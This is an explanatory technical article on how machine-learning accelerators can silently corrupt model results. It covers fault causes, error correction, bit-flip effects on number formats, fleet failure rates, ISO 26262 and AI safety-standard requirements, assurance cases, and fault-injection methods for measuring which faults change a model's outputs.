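# Checking that machine-learning accelerator hardware adds no new faults: self-tests, weight checks and hardware assurance

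## How an accelerator can change a model's results

A trained neural network consists of a structure and a large set of learned numbers called weights. To run the network, a computer combines the weights with the input through multiplications and additions, often billions of them for a single answer. Most of this work now happens on accelerators, which are chips, or parts of chips, built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and cars. An accelerator is meant to make a model faster without changing its answers, but the chip or the software that drives it can introduce errors.

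A model can pass its tests on one machine and then give different answers on another chip, with no crash or error message. In January 2026, a developer found that small language models wrote sensible text on an iPhone 15 Pro, but the same code produced gibberish on an iPhone 16 Pro Max. The developer printed the numbers inside the network on each device. They started out the same and then diverged: where the older phone and a Mac both had 53.875, the newer phone had 191.5. Days later, the release notes of MLX (2026), the machine-learning library involved, listed a correction titled "Fix nax condition for iphone". NAX is the library's label for matrix units in newer Apple GPUs, and some programmers who followed the case concluded that the library had wrongly treated this phone model as having them. If they are right, the error came from the library and the chip was not defective.

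### Faults in every copy and faults in one device

Small differences in the last digits are normal because chips add numbers in different orders and round as they go. Larger differences need an explanation. It is important to know whether every copy of the chip shares the cause.

A design error is present in every chip built from that design. For example, early units of Intel's Pentium processor, launched in 1993, got certain divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table lacked a few entries. The flaw became public only in 1994. Mistakes in drivers and numerical libraries behave similarly. *MPS SDPA Attention Kernel Regression on A14-class (M1) in macOS 26.3.1*, a post on Apple's developer forum, describes one. After an operating-system update, a model that relied heavily on attention (the operation that relates each part of an input to the others) crashed or produced garbage on Macs with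 the M1 chip. The same program, model file and inputs worked on M2 and later chips. Comparing two M1 machines could have missed the fault, because both could have given the same wrong answer.

A random hardware fault affects a single device, and other devices from the same production line may be perfect. Comparing two copies of the device is therefore a good way to detect such a fault. Testing only a sample doesn't work, because an engineer who tests one chip thoroughly may catch a design error but learns very little about the next thousand chips.

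### From the disk to the multiplier

A weight starts as one or a few bytes in a file, and disks occasionally return different bytes from those written. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) describes two large field studies of this problem. The physics laboratory CERN wrote about 97 petabytes in 2007 and found 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data, roughly one byte in a billion. A 2008 study by the storage company NetApp followed 1.53 million drives for 41 months and counted over 400,000 checksum mismatches, including 30,000 that the controllers managing groups of drives had missed.

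The program then copies the file into the main memory of the host, the ordinary computer to which the accelerator belongs. A bit can flip in that memory. The host's processor often converts the weights to a more compact number format or reorders them to suit the accelerator, and a bug or a faulty processor core can change the numbers during this step. The weights then travel to the accelerator over a link, usually PCI Express. The link attaches a checksum to every packet and resends damaged ones, so electrical noise mostly causes delays. The checksum doesn't detect a copy that stops early, lands at the wrong address or starts before the data are complete.

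On the accelerator, the weights are stored in on-board memory. Data-centre chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Meta, the owner of Facebook, reported in July 2025 that hardware failures in parts such as on-chip memory, HBM, processing grids and network switches caused over 66% of the interruptions during training of its Llama 3 models. New hardware can introduce new problems. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that when Meta added AMD's MI350X GPUs to its previously all-NVIDIA fleet, its engineers had to resolve HBM faults, memory-access faults in a processor made of several chiplets, and silent corruption. The rate of training failures has since fallen to less than half its peak.

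A weight passes from on-board memory through small, fast memories (caches and registers) into the arithmetic units, which multiply it by an input and add the product to a running sum. Defects along this path can cause recognisable patterns of error. In *LLM-PRISM*, Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026) simulated single defects in the design of NVIDIA's H100 GPU. A stuck bit in a tensor core, the unit that multiplies matrices, corrupted 3-by-3 patches of the result, always at the same bit position. A defect in an ordinary multiply-and-add unit left most results correct but produced a few wildly wrong values. A defect in a cache line corrupted an entire row of the matrix.

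A faulty chip can return different wrong answers for the same operation. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced a fault at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to matrix multiplication on one GPU and repeated the operation 920,000 times. The right answer was −8.58 × 10^20. When the GPU made an error, it returned a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, or infinity.

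The arithmetic also depends on control circuits, which schedule the work and route the results. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and found that faults in this control logic often corrupted 20–75% of the output of one of the GPU's processor blocks. Faults can also corrupt numbers other than weights. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, describe a training job at ByteDance in which a GPU miscalculated a simple remainder while fitting token numbers to the size of the vocabulary. A later step used the wrong number to look up a table entry, and the program crashed at a line of code that was correct.

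### Physical causes

A transient fault happens once. A cosmic ray or another energetic particle strikes a circuit and flips a bit without damaging the hardware, so repeating the calculation gives the correct result.

A permanent fault persists once it appears. Typically, a point in the circuit is stuck at 0 or 1 whatever the input. Tyagi and colleagues list three origins: defects that factory tests missed, weak structures that fail early in service, and wear over the chip's life.

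Intermittent faults come and go with temperature, voltage and workload, usually because timing margins are thin. In each clock cycle, a signal has to pass through a chain of transistors and settle, and designers leave some slack for heat and low voltage. A weak transistor or a poor connection uses up that slack. Janusz Rajski of the design-software company Siemens EDA explains in Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* that a small delay can produce a wrong result on a long path but has no effect on a short one. Errors can also depend on the data. On the faulty GPU that Lei and colleagues examined, they appeared only when the inputs fell within certain numerical ranges, and only one of 50 identical runs of a small training program went wrong.

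Sources label faults differently. Lei and colleagues call all their cases permanent because the faults recurred on the same devices, although every one was also erratic. Meta's post lists load-dependent faults under "transient errors". Both count as intermittent in the sense used here.

Sources disagree somewhat about whether manufacture or ageing does more harm. Semiconductor Engineering reports an industry belief that about 80% of silent errors come from manufacturing defects that testing missed. Zheng and colleagues, however, found that only 25% of confirmed cases in ByteDance's GPUs showed up in tests before deployment, and 40% surfaced around a year after deployment. The GPU vendor's analysis pointed to electrical resistance that drifts under sustained heavy use. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a marginal connection can pass its factory test and fail only once wear has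 used up the remaining slack. The ByteDance study is decent evidence that a single test at installation is not enough, but it covers only 23 defective GPUs in one company's fleet, so it is weak evidence for any particular timetable.

### Four outcomes

Whatever its cause, a fault ends in one of four ways. Tung and colleagues take the definitions from the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware:

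- Benign: the program's output stays the same, for instance because the program multiplies the damaged value by zero.
- Corrected: the hardware detects the error and repairs it.
- Detected but unrecoverable: the hardware raises an alarm but cannot restore the right value, so the work has to stop or start again.
- Silent: the output is wrong and the hardware gives no sign of it. This is silent data corruption, or SDC.

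The outcome depends on the program as well as the fault. A stuck bit has no effect on a calculation that never uses it, but it can corrupt the next one that does. Tung and colleagues simulated faults in a GPU design with error correction in its caches and memory. About 25,000 combinations of fault and test program ended in silent corruption and 28,000 in an alarm or a hang, so nearly half of the combinations that had any effect were silent.

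### What error correction covers

Memory can repair itself because it holds more bits than the data need. These extra bits form an error-correcting code (ECC), and a small version shows how one works. Take the data bits 1011 and seven numbered positions. The data go into positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits go into 1, 2 and 4. The hardware sets each check bit so that its group contains an even number of ones:

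- check bit 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7
- check bit 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7
- check bit 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7

The stored word is then 0110011. If the bit at position 6 flips, the word becomes 0110001. The group for check bit 1 still has an even number of 1s, but the groups for check bits 2 and 4 now have an odd number. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 2 + 4 = 6, the position of the bad bit, so the hardware flips that bit back.

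One more check bit, which makes the number of ones in the whole word even, lets the hardware distinguish single flips from double flips. After two flips, the total is even again but at least one group fails its check, so the hardware can report the error but cannot correct it. Three flips can produce the same check results as one, in which case the hardware flips a correct bit and passes on a wrong word. Server memory commonly uses this scheme with 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, an overhead of 12.5%.

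Check bits don't protect arithmetic, because they detect changes to a number that should stay the same, and a multiplication produces a new number. If the multiplier gets it wrong, the hardware computes fresh check bits for the wrong result as it writes it to memory, and every later ECC check passes. The general remedy is to do the calculation more than once. According to Tung and colleagues, detecting an error by comparison takes twice the hardware or time, and correcting it by majority vote takes three times as much, which is why designers leave most arithmetic logic without such protection.

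In the incidents that Zheng and colleagues analysed, ECC protected the host and GPU memory, and neither was the source of the corruption. The faults were in logic, more often in the units for complex mathematical functions than in the tensor cores. In the Semiconductor Engineering article, Adam Cron of Synopsys, another design-software company, likewise named floating-point and arithmetic units as prime candidates for such faults.

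### What one flipped bit does

The damage from a flipped bit depends mostly on which bit it is. The common 32-bit floating-point format, FP32, has one sign bit *s*, eight exponent bits *e* and 23 mantissa bits *m*, and for ordinary values it represents

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m / 2^23)

In 32-bit floating point, 0.5 has a sign and mantissa of zero and a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the exponent, making it 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Flipping the lowest mantissa bit instead adds 2^−24 to the value, about 6 × 10^−8, which a user is unlikely to notice. A weight of exactly 1.0 has a stored exponent of 127, and flipping its top exponent bit turns it into infinity.

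16-bit formats divide their bits between range and precision in different ways. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits of FP32 and cuts the mantissa to seven bits, while FP16 has five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits.

| Format | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit | 0.5 after a flip of the lowest mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.50000006 |
| BF16 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.5039 |
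| FP16 | 32,768 | 0.5005 |

Integers have no exponent, so a flipped bit can do only limited damage. In the 8-bit format INT8, the top bit counts as −128. The number 5 is 00000101, and flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. Programs that use INT8 weights multiply each integer by a scale factor to recover the real value. With a scale of 0.01, the flip moves the weight from 0.05 to −1.23, which is still a large error. The scale factor is usually a floating-point number, and flipping one of its bits changes every weight that uses it.

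A fault typically does more than flip a single bit. Tung and colleagues simulated stuck bits in a cut-down GPU with two processor blocks and found that 50.68% of corrupted values had turned to zero, while another 48.31% were wrong but ordinary-looking numbers. Only 1.01% were infinities or "not a number", the special values that software most often checks for. Among the flips, fewer than 40% involved only one bit, and the exponent bits were affected least. The simulation left out timing faults, though they argue that these would spread along the same paths and leave similar errors. The effect of such errors on a model's answers has to be measured separately.

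### How often it happens

The usual estimate of silent faults, as Semiconductor Engineering gave it in 2025, is about one machine in 1,000 in the fleets of Google and Meta. In July 2025, Meta put the rate at one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for bit flips of the kind radiation causes. The published observations behind these numbers are largely of ordinary processors, so the numbers are a rough guide for accelerators.

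Training runs give more direct evidence. In 2024, Meta reported that training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. It attributed six of those interruptions (1.4%) to silent corruption, or one every nine days. This count is probably too low, because it includes only corruption that stopped the run and that engineers then traced to its source. In its December 2023 report on the Gemini models, Google estimated that silent corruption occurred every week or two. In 2026, Lei and colleagues counted 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours, equivalent to one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs.

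Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, still warns against exaggerating the problem, which is real but "is not going to break computing". Whether such rates are tolerable depends on the application's failure budget. The rates are also averages across devices that differ widely in reliability. The 18 incidents at ByteDance were traced to just 13 faulty GPUs, so the risk to the owner of a single accelerator depends mostly on whether that chip is faulty.

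## Writing the requirement: how many faults are tolerable

Nobody can prove that an accelerator meets the requirement "moving the model to this accelerator adds no faults". The wording doesn't define a fault, and two healthy chips can differ in the last digits of a result. It would also require a failure rate of zero, which no chip has, because a cosmic ray can cause a fault in any of them.

Testing can put an upper limit on a failure rate but can't show that the rate is zero. If failures occur independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. An engineer who sees no failures in T hours can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/T. Running 20,000 chips for 30 days gives 14.4 million chip-hours, so if none fail, the upper limit is one failure per 4.8 million chip-hours. The test misses silent errors unless somebody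 checks the chips' answers.

The requirement becomes testable when engineers split it into narrower claims:

- The design claim: the accelerator, with its drivers and libraries, computes what the specification says, within a stated tolerance.
- The weights claim: the weights in use are the ones the developer approved.
- The random-fault claim: hardware faults that no check detects occur less often than a stated rate.

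These claims need different kinds of evidence. Microchip's safety glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, defines a systematic failure as one with a fixed cause that only a change to the design, manufacturing process or procedures can remove. Statistics cannot predict such failures, and identical chips share them, so the design claim needs a comparison with an independent reference. Random hardware failures are unpredictable in any one device, but statistics can predict their rate across many devices, which is why the random-fault claim includes a rate. The weights claim is the simplest to test because a computer can compare two sets of bytes exactly.

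A claim holds only for the configuration that engineers examined. The operating-system update that broke attention on M1 Macs made the design claim false for those machines, although the chip had not changed. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from a British engineering institution, recommends version control for hardware, data and third-party libraries as well as for a system's own software.

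### Linking claims to evidence

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system has a required property. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), of the London consultancy Adelard, wrote templates for assurance cases for autonomous systems that contain machine learning. The work was for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. The templates have three basic elements: a claim that the system has some property, evidence in the form of facts relevant to that claim, and an argument, which is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to settle with evidence, so the engineer replaces it step by step with narrower claims.

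One kind of step makes a vague term precise, for instance by turning "rarely wrong" into a number of failures per billion hours. Another splits a claim into parts. A third replaces a claim about one object with a claim about an equivalent object. Each step needs its own justification, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. An argument about accelerators can easily go wrong in these justifications. For example, an engineer who tests one chip and then approves a thousand has assumed that the chips are equivalent, but manufacturing defects can make them differ.

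The templates also record reasons for doubt, or defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a log showing more silent corruption than the claim allows. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. The case for an accelerator might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The design computes what is specified | Outputs match a reference within the tolerance | The tests never used the matrix sizes that trigger a faulty routine in the library |
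| The weights in use are the approved ones | Their digest matches the recorded one | The program computed the digest from the host's copy, before the transfer to the accelerator |
| Undetected random faults stay below a stated rate | A failure-rate calculation, with coverage measured by fault injection | The engineers injected stuck bits, but many real faults are timing faults |

Answering a reviewer's doubt usually adds claims and evidence to the assurance case, but it rarely produces a trustworthy probability that the top claim is true. Bloomfield and colleagues describe calculating confidence as "very much a research topic", and in many situations engineers instead judge whether a doubt is still significant.

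The case also has to address what a model has learned separately from how the hardware behaves when it fails. A car's camera system can miss a pedestrian because its training was poor or because the chip miscalculated. Accuracy tests on thousands of images are good evidence about the training but weak evidence about the hardware, since the chip that ran them probably had no faults. Bloomfield and colleagues give separate templates for a sensor based on machine learning and for a safety monitor with environmental, health and behaviour guards.

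### Failure rates and coverage

For the random-fault claim, engineers usually state the rate in FIT (failures in time). One FIT is one failure per billion hours of device operation. A 1,000 FIT chip fails on average once in a million hours, or about 114 years, but a group of 1,000 such chips averages one failure every six weeks.

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's failure rate that its safety mechanisms, such as error correction and self-tests, detect or control. If every failure matters, the rest is

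undetected rate = raw rate × (1 − coverage)

Microchip calls the remainder the residual FIT rate and also adjusts it for the circuits that the application actually uses.

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, turns these ideas into three measures. It grades safety requirements by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D (the strictest). According to ISO, the hardware part of the standard applies to both programmable and fixed-function chips, so it covers accelerators too.

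The single-point fault metric measures how much of the failure rate is kept from directly causing a hazard. A single-point fault is one that no safety mechanism covers. A residual fault is the part of a fault that gets past the mechanism meant to catch it.

The latent-fault metric covers faults that stay hidden and do no harm on their own. Suppose two circuits perform the same calculation and a comparator raises an alarm when their results differ. If the comparator breaks, nobody notices because the answers are still right, but no alarm will sound when one of the circuits fails later.

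Let λ be the total safety-related failure rate, λ_S the rate of single-point and residual faults, and λ_L the rate of latent faults. Then

single-point fault metric = 1 − λ_S / λ

latent-fault metric = 1 − λ_L / (λ − λ_S)

Both metrics are proportions, while the third measure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), is an absolute rate. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (*In Compliance Magazine*) describes it as a calculated estimate of how often random hardware failures lead to a hazard.

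The chip maker Infineon lists the targets from the 2018 edition of the standard. Texas Instruments (2021) published the same measures for one of its products, a small chip for a car's internal network:

| Measure | Target at ASIL D | Network chip |
|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 99% | 80.75% |
| Latent-fault metric | at least 90% | 90.37% |
| PMHF | below 10 FIT | 3.67 FIT |

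The network chip has a raw failure rate of 19.31 FIT, of which 19.08 FIT affects safety. Diagnostics leave 3.67 FIT undetected, so the single-point figure is 1 − 3.67/19.08, or about 81%. The chip is well below the limit for the absolute rate because it is small and seldom fails, although its own diagnostics miss almost a fifth of the failures that affect safety. A car maker could still use it in an ASIL D system if other parts of the system caught enough of the missed failures.

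A large accelerator is likely to have the opposite problem. With a raw rate of 1,000 FIT and 99% coverage, it would meet the single-point target, but the remaining 10 FIT would use up the whole PMHF limit. According to the chip maker Renesas, that limit applies to an electronic system, not a single chip, so it must also cover the sensors, memory and power supply. To stay within a tenth of the limit, the accelerator would need 99.9% coverage. This calculation assumes that every undetected fault is dangerous, which is pessimistic if the neural network can tolerate some of them.

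The tables that Infineon reproduces present these targets as a "possible source" from which a project can derive its own. Confirming a PMHF of 10 FIT by observation would take 300 million chip-hours without a failure, or 20,000 chips running for about 20 months. Designers therefore calculate the PMHF from estimated failure rates for the parts of a chip and estimated coverage, and its accuracy depends on those estimates.

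### What the AI standards require of hardware

Standards bodies have begun to write separate documents for AI, but on hardware these mostly refer back to older standards. The most general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces without changes. Its one-paragraph clause on AI hardware states that hardware faults can disturb an algorithm's control flow, inputs or outputs, and that reliable hardware is as important for AI as for other software. For fault models (descriptions of how a circuit can fail), it refers readers to IEC 61508-2, the hardware part of the general functional-safety standard, and to ISO 26262-11, the guidelines on semiconductors.

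A later clause of TR 5469 describes the vulnerability of deep neural networks to soft errors (transient bit flips) as low, and suggests altering individual weights as a stand-in for hardware faults. This is weak support for tolerating faults in an accelerator. The defective GPUs at ByteDance made errors repeatedly and mostly in their logic, and a logic fault can corrupt many results at once while leaving the stored weights intact.

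TR 5469 does not set an acceptable failure rate. When developers cannot prove that a function is correct, they are to derive its target failure rate from the goal for the whole system and justify the choice. The target and the desired confidence level then determine how much testing they need.

For cars, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions. It extends ISO 21448 to cover shortcomings of a function that works as designed, such as failing to recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Its scope includes "random hardware errors of AI elements". ISO considers it impossible to write detailed requirements that would reduce the risk enough in every application, so developers must build an assurance argument for each project.

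UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American safety organisation UL, also relies on an assurance case. Bloomfield and colleagues cite it as an example of a standard that sets high-level objectives without prescribing how to demonstrate them. Under such a standard, developers have to propose and defend a failure rate for the accelerator.

ISO and IEC are following their technical report with a more specific technical specification, TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says it is needed because the existing general standards do not cover AI comprehensively, which makes AI hard for industries to adopt. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project entry for Part 1, describes requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft in 2026, and the comment period listed in ISO/IEC's *Artificial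 intelligence* closed in April.

ISO is also replacing its specification for cars with a full International Standard in several parts. By October 2026 it had registered projects for definitions and concepts and for general requirements, the latter titled *Road Vehicles*. Their scopes refer to "AI errors" and no longer name random hardware errors, so it is unclear how much of the new standard will cover chips.

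A separate project, led by experts from China and the United States, covers hardware safety and aims to set numerical targets. *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026) quotes Li Bo of China's automotive standards institute, who put the maximum failure rate for autonomous driving at one incident per 10,000 hours of operation. Li wants to divide that allowance among the AI subsystems. One incident per 10,000 hours is 100,000 FIT, 10,000 times the ASIL D limit. The two limits cover different failures, since the ASIL D limit applies only to hazards from random hardware failures. A requirement that gives a rate without defining the failure could therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

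### A budget for 20,000 chips

Data centres have no ASIL, so an operator can start from the job. Take a training run on 20,000 accelerators that lasts 30 days, and assume a raw rate of 1,000 FIT per chip. The run uses 20,000 × 720 = 14.4 million chip-hours, so the expected number of failures is

14.4 million × 1,000 / 1 billion = 14.4

With 99% coverage, 10 FIT per chip remains undetected, and the expected number of undetected failures falls to 0.144. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one undetected failure is 1 − e^(−0.144), or about 13%.

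| Coverage | Undetected rate per chip | Expected undetected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 FIT | 14.4 | almost 100% |
| 90% | 100 FIT | 1.44 | 76% |
| 99% | 10 FIT | 0.144 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 1 FIT | 0.0144 | 1.4% |

At 99% coverage, the run still has about 14 failures, because coverage affects only how many are detected. Nearly all of them raise an alarm, so the operator has to repeat work and replace chips instead of ending up with wrong results.

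Whether 10 FIT is acceptable depends on how many chips are in use and for how long. At that rate, a car that runs for 10,000 hours in its life has a one-in-10,000 chance of an undetected failure. A million such cars would have about 100 undetected failures.

Records from real training runs suggest that the budget's 10 FIT is optimistic for data-centre GPUs. ByteDance's 18 silent-corruption incidents in 35 million GPU-hours amount to about 510 FIT. Meta's six interruptions on 16,384 GPUs in 54 days amount to about 280 FIT. The real rates are probably higher. These figures count only corruption that got past the chips' own safeguards, so they should be compared with the budget's 10 FIT, not its 1,000 FIT. At ByteDance's rate, the 30-day run would have about seven silent incidents. Either the raw failure rate is higher than the budget assumes or the coverage is lower, but we can't tell which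 from incident counts alone.

### When a few chips cause most of the errors

The budget treats all chips as equally likely to fail. Real fleets are different: ByteDance traced its 18 incidents to just 13 GPUs.

Suppose that 19,999 of the 20,000 chips have a rate of 10 FIT for undetected errors, and that one has a marginal circuit and returns a wrong result every 100 hours on average, a rate of 10 million FIT. In 30 days that chip produces about 7.2 errors, while all the others together produce 0.144. The fleet average is then about 510 FIT, which happens to match ByteDance's figure, but it is about 50 times higher than a healthy chip's rate and almost 20,000 times lower than the defective chip's.

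In this example, removing the defective chip would eliminate 98% of the errors, while halving the error rate of all the healthy chips would eliminate about 1%. An operator who relied on the average might still try to improve every chip slightly. The buyer of a single accelerator has a 1-in-20,000 chance of receiving the defective chip, and would then see an error every few days.

The coverage figure can mislead in the same way. A coverage of 99% means that the safety mechanisms handle 99% of the failure rate across all the ways the chip can fail, not that they catch 99 of every 100 errors from a particular defective chip. If the defect is in a circuit that no mechanism checks, all its errors can go undetected.

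FIT also counts failures rather than wrong answers. A transient fault that may spoil one calculation counts the same as a permanent fault in an arithmetic unit that can spoil thousands every second until somebody finds it. The damage therefore depends heavily on how long a defective chip stays in service. A test that removed the marginal chip within 24 hours would reduce the expected number of errors from 7.2 to 0.24.

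A usable random-fault requirement for a fleet must therefore limit the rate of undetected failures in healthy chips and, separately, how many defective chips may remain in service and for how long. For a single device in a car, the second limit becomes a maximum time between a fault and its detection. The right values depend on how much harm a wrong result does, and many wrong intermediate results in a neural network never change its answer.

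## Measuring which hardware faults change a model's outputs

An engineer can leave faults that never change a model's answer out of a failure budget, but only after measuring what fraction of faults do change it. If a chip has 1,000 FIT of undetected faults and 2% of them change an answer, the rate of wrong answers is 20 FIT. The usual way to measure that 2% is fault injection, in which the engineer runs the model normally, runs it again with a deliberate fault, and compares the outputs. The measured fraction depends heavily on choices the engineer makes before the first run.

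### Planning a campaign

The engineer first chooses the level of the system at which to inject faults. Injecting them closer to the circuit is more realistic, but the runs take far longer.

| Level | What the engineer changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logic gates | One wire in a simulation of the finished circuit | Too slow for whole neural networks |
| Circuit description | One signal or stored bit in the source code of the design | Slow, and usually only the chip's designers have the source |
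| Instructions | One register while a real GPU runs the program | Misses faults in scheduling and other hidden circuits |
| Model software | One weight or intermediate value | Misses crashes, wrong addresses and control faults |

Gate-level simulation takes far more computing time than software injection. Tung and colleagues needed over three million simulator-hours to test short programs this way. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, made over 13 million software injections into language models in about 4,800 GPU-hours, or 1.3 seconds each.

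The fault model defines what goes wrong and for how long. An engineer can imitate a particle strike by flipping a bit once and letting the run continue, or a permanent defect by holding a wire at 0 or 1 throughout. The choice of sites matters just as much, because only random sites give an estimate of the average fault's effect. Hand-picked critical sites show how bad a fault can be but reveal little about the average.

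The measurement has to use inputs that the model handles well. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that faults had little measurable effect on a test in languages such as Haitian Creole, because the models were close to guessing even without faults.

Studies differ widely in what they count as a harmful change. Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, count any token (a word or piece of a word) that differs from the fault-free output, so even a harmless synonym is a silent corruption. Sun and colleagues count wrong final answers in maths and multiple-choice tests, and report changes in average scores. An average can hide damage because a fault sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one. In their tests, scores on the TruthfulQA benchmark rose under faults in the arithmetic. A test of whether the hardware adds faults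 should therefore compare the model's output with the same model's fault-free output rather than with the answer key.

In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues first record one fault-free run. Then, for each fault, they reset the design, inject the fault, run the software, remove the fault and compare the results with the fault-free run. This comparison works only if the model gives the same output every time it runs without a fault, so Huang and colleagues switch off the random word choice that chatbots normally use.

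### How many injections are enough

If n randomly injected faults cause no harmful results, the engineer can say with 95% confidence that the harmful share of faults is below about 3/n. With 3,000 injections, the limit is 0.1%. The limit for chips that run without failing works the same way.

That still leaves room for many harmful faults. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, and 0.1% of them is 112 million. If just 1,000 bits would each ruin the model when flipped, the chance that 3,000 random flips include one of them is about one in 37,000, so the campaign would almost certainly miss them. A random hardware fault is no more likely than a test flip to hit one of these bits, so the gap is tolerable for a claim about random faults, but not for a claim about attackers, who can choose which bit to flip.

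Choosing how many runs each bit position gets is often better than adding more runs. If 3,000 flips are spread at random over 16-bit numbers, each bit position gets only about 190. An engineer who suspects one position can give it a fixed number of runs and later weight the result by how often faults occur there. Chai and colleagues gave each position they tested 500 runs per model. A rate of 0.4% is only two of those runs, so small differences between the low-order bits in their results could easily be due to chance.

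Repeating an experiment on the same question adds less evidence than it seems to. Sun and colleagues made 1,000 injections per input in their multiple-choice and maths tests, and used subsets of about 100 inputs for the standard benchmarks. Their millions of runs are therefore strong evidence about those questions but weaker evidence about others. More runs also can't make up for a bad fault model, because testing even a million single-bit flips can't put a limit on the harm from a broken scheduler.

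### What a broken gate does to a GPU's results

For data-centre GPUs, the gate-level work by Tung and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, is the best available check on the usual fault models. They wrote 63 micro-benchmarks, small programs that each perform one kind of operation (such as addition or matrix multiplication) in one number format. In each simulation, they held one wire at 0 or 1 and ran a program on generated test data. They counted a run as a hang if it took more than twice its normal time. If the chip raised no alarm, they compared the output memory with that of a fault-free run.

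The researchers first discarded fault sites that a program could not reach, which cut the list from 6,925 to 1,507 in one benchmark. Their results therefore leave out the many faults that could not affect the program.

The silent cases contained about 600 million corrupted values, an average of 24,000 per case. Only about 1% were infinities or NaN ("not a number"), while about half were zeros. Tung and colleagues attribute the large share of zeros to faults in the control logic that cancel an operation, leaving the output memory with its initial zeros. In a real program, that memory might hold values from an earlier calculation, so the share of zeros is probably due partly to the set-up.

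Single-bit flips made up under 40% of the flips in this GPU, compared with 72–98% in a study of ordinary processors at Alibaba. The wrong values also formed patterns in memory. GPUs handle calculations in groups of 32, and one bad circuit can serve every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth calculation in a group, so errors recur at those intervals.

The usual software experiment flips one random bit in one random number. Compared with the gate-level results, it corrupts far too few values, spreads them too randomly and changes too few bits in each. It also hits the exponent too often, because defects affected the exponent bits least. Exponent flips do the most damage to a single value, so the experiment overstates the harm per value. But it also understates how many values go wrong, and no simple factor corrects for both errors.

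Tung and colleagues simulated permanent defects, so their results don't discredit the single-bit model for a particle that strikes a memory cell. For defects, they propose drawing software faults from the measured patterns. They would divide an array of results into chunks that match the groups of 32, then choose at random whether values in each chunk become zero, NaN, infinity or an ordinary number with several flipped bits.

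Their percentages count corrupted values, not faults. A control fault that corrupts half the output adds far more to the count than a defect in one multiplier. A program that searches for infinities and NaN needs to find only one in the whole output to detect a fault, so it might catch many more than 1% of faults. The micro-benchmarks also check only the result of a single operation, so someone would have to run a network to learn whether a fault changes its answer.

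### Small networks on embedded accelerators

Nabil and colleagues at the design-software company Siemens tested NVDLA, an accelerator whose design NVIDIA has made public. They ran the circuit description on an emulator, a large machine that imitates a chip before anyone manufactures it, and connected the emulator to a simulated processor running the normal driver software. This setup was about 1,000 times faster than ordinary simulation. The accelerator ran ResNet-18, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories.

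A single fault reduced accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults reduced it by 95%. These figures are a rough guide at best. The faults were worse than average because they were in critical signals that an analysis tool had picked out, some of them 512 bits wide. The paper also describes the 10% both as lost accuracy and as the share of faults detected by comparison with correct results. The second reading fits the numbers well. If each fault independently has a 10% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of 32 is 1 − 0.9^32, or 97%. In that case, the faults need not have reinforced each other, and running a known image missed nine out of ten single faults.

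Arm's Ethos-U55 is a small accelerator for embedded devices. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) ran two image classifiers and a speech recogniser, injecting over two million bit flips per network into the accelerator's circuit description. They assumed that error correction or parity protects the memory, so they injected the flips into the logic. For images, they counted a fault as harmful only if it changed the top label.

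They set the accelerator's limit by taking the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows for a car's whole chipset and giving the accelerator a share in proportion to its area. At 0.3 milliseconds per answer, this allows the smallest version about one wrong answer in 10^16. They concluded that all four versions exceed their limits even without counting crashes, although the paper is inconsistent about the error rates.

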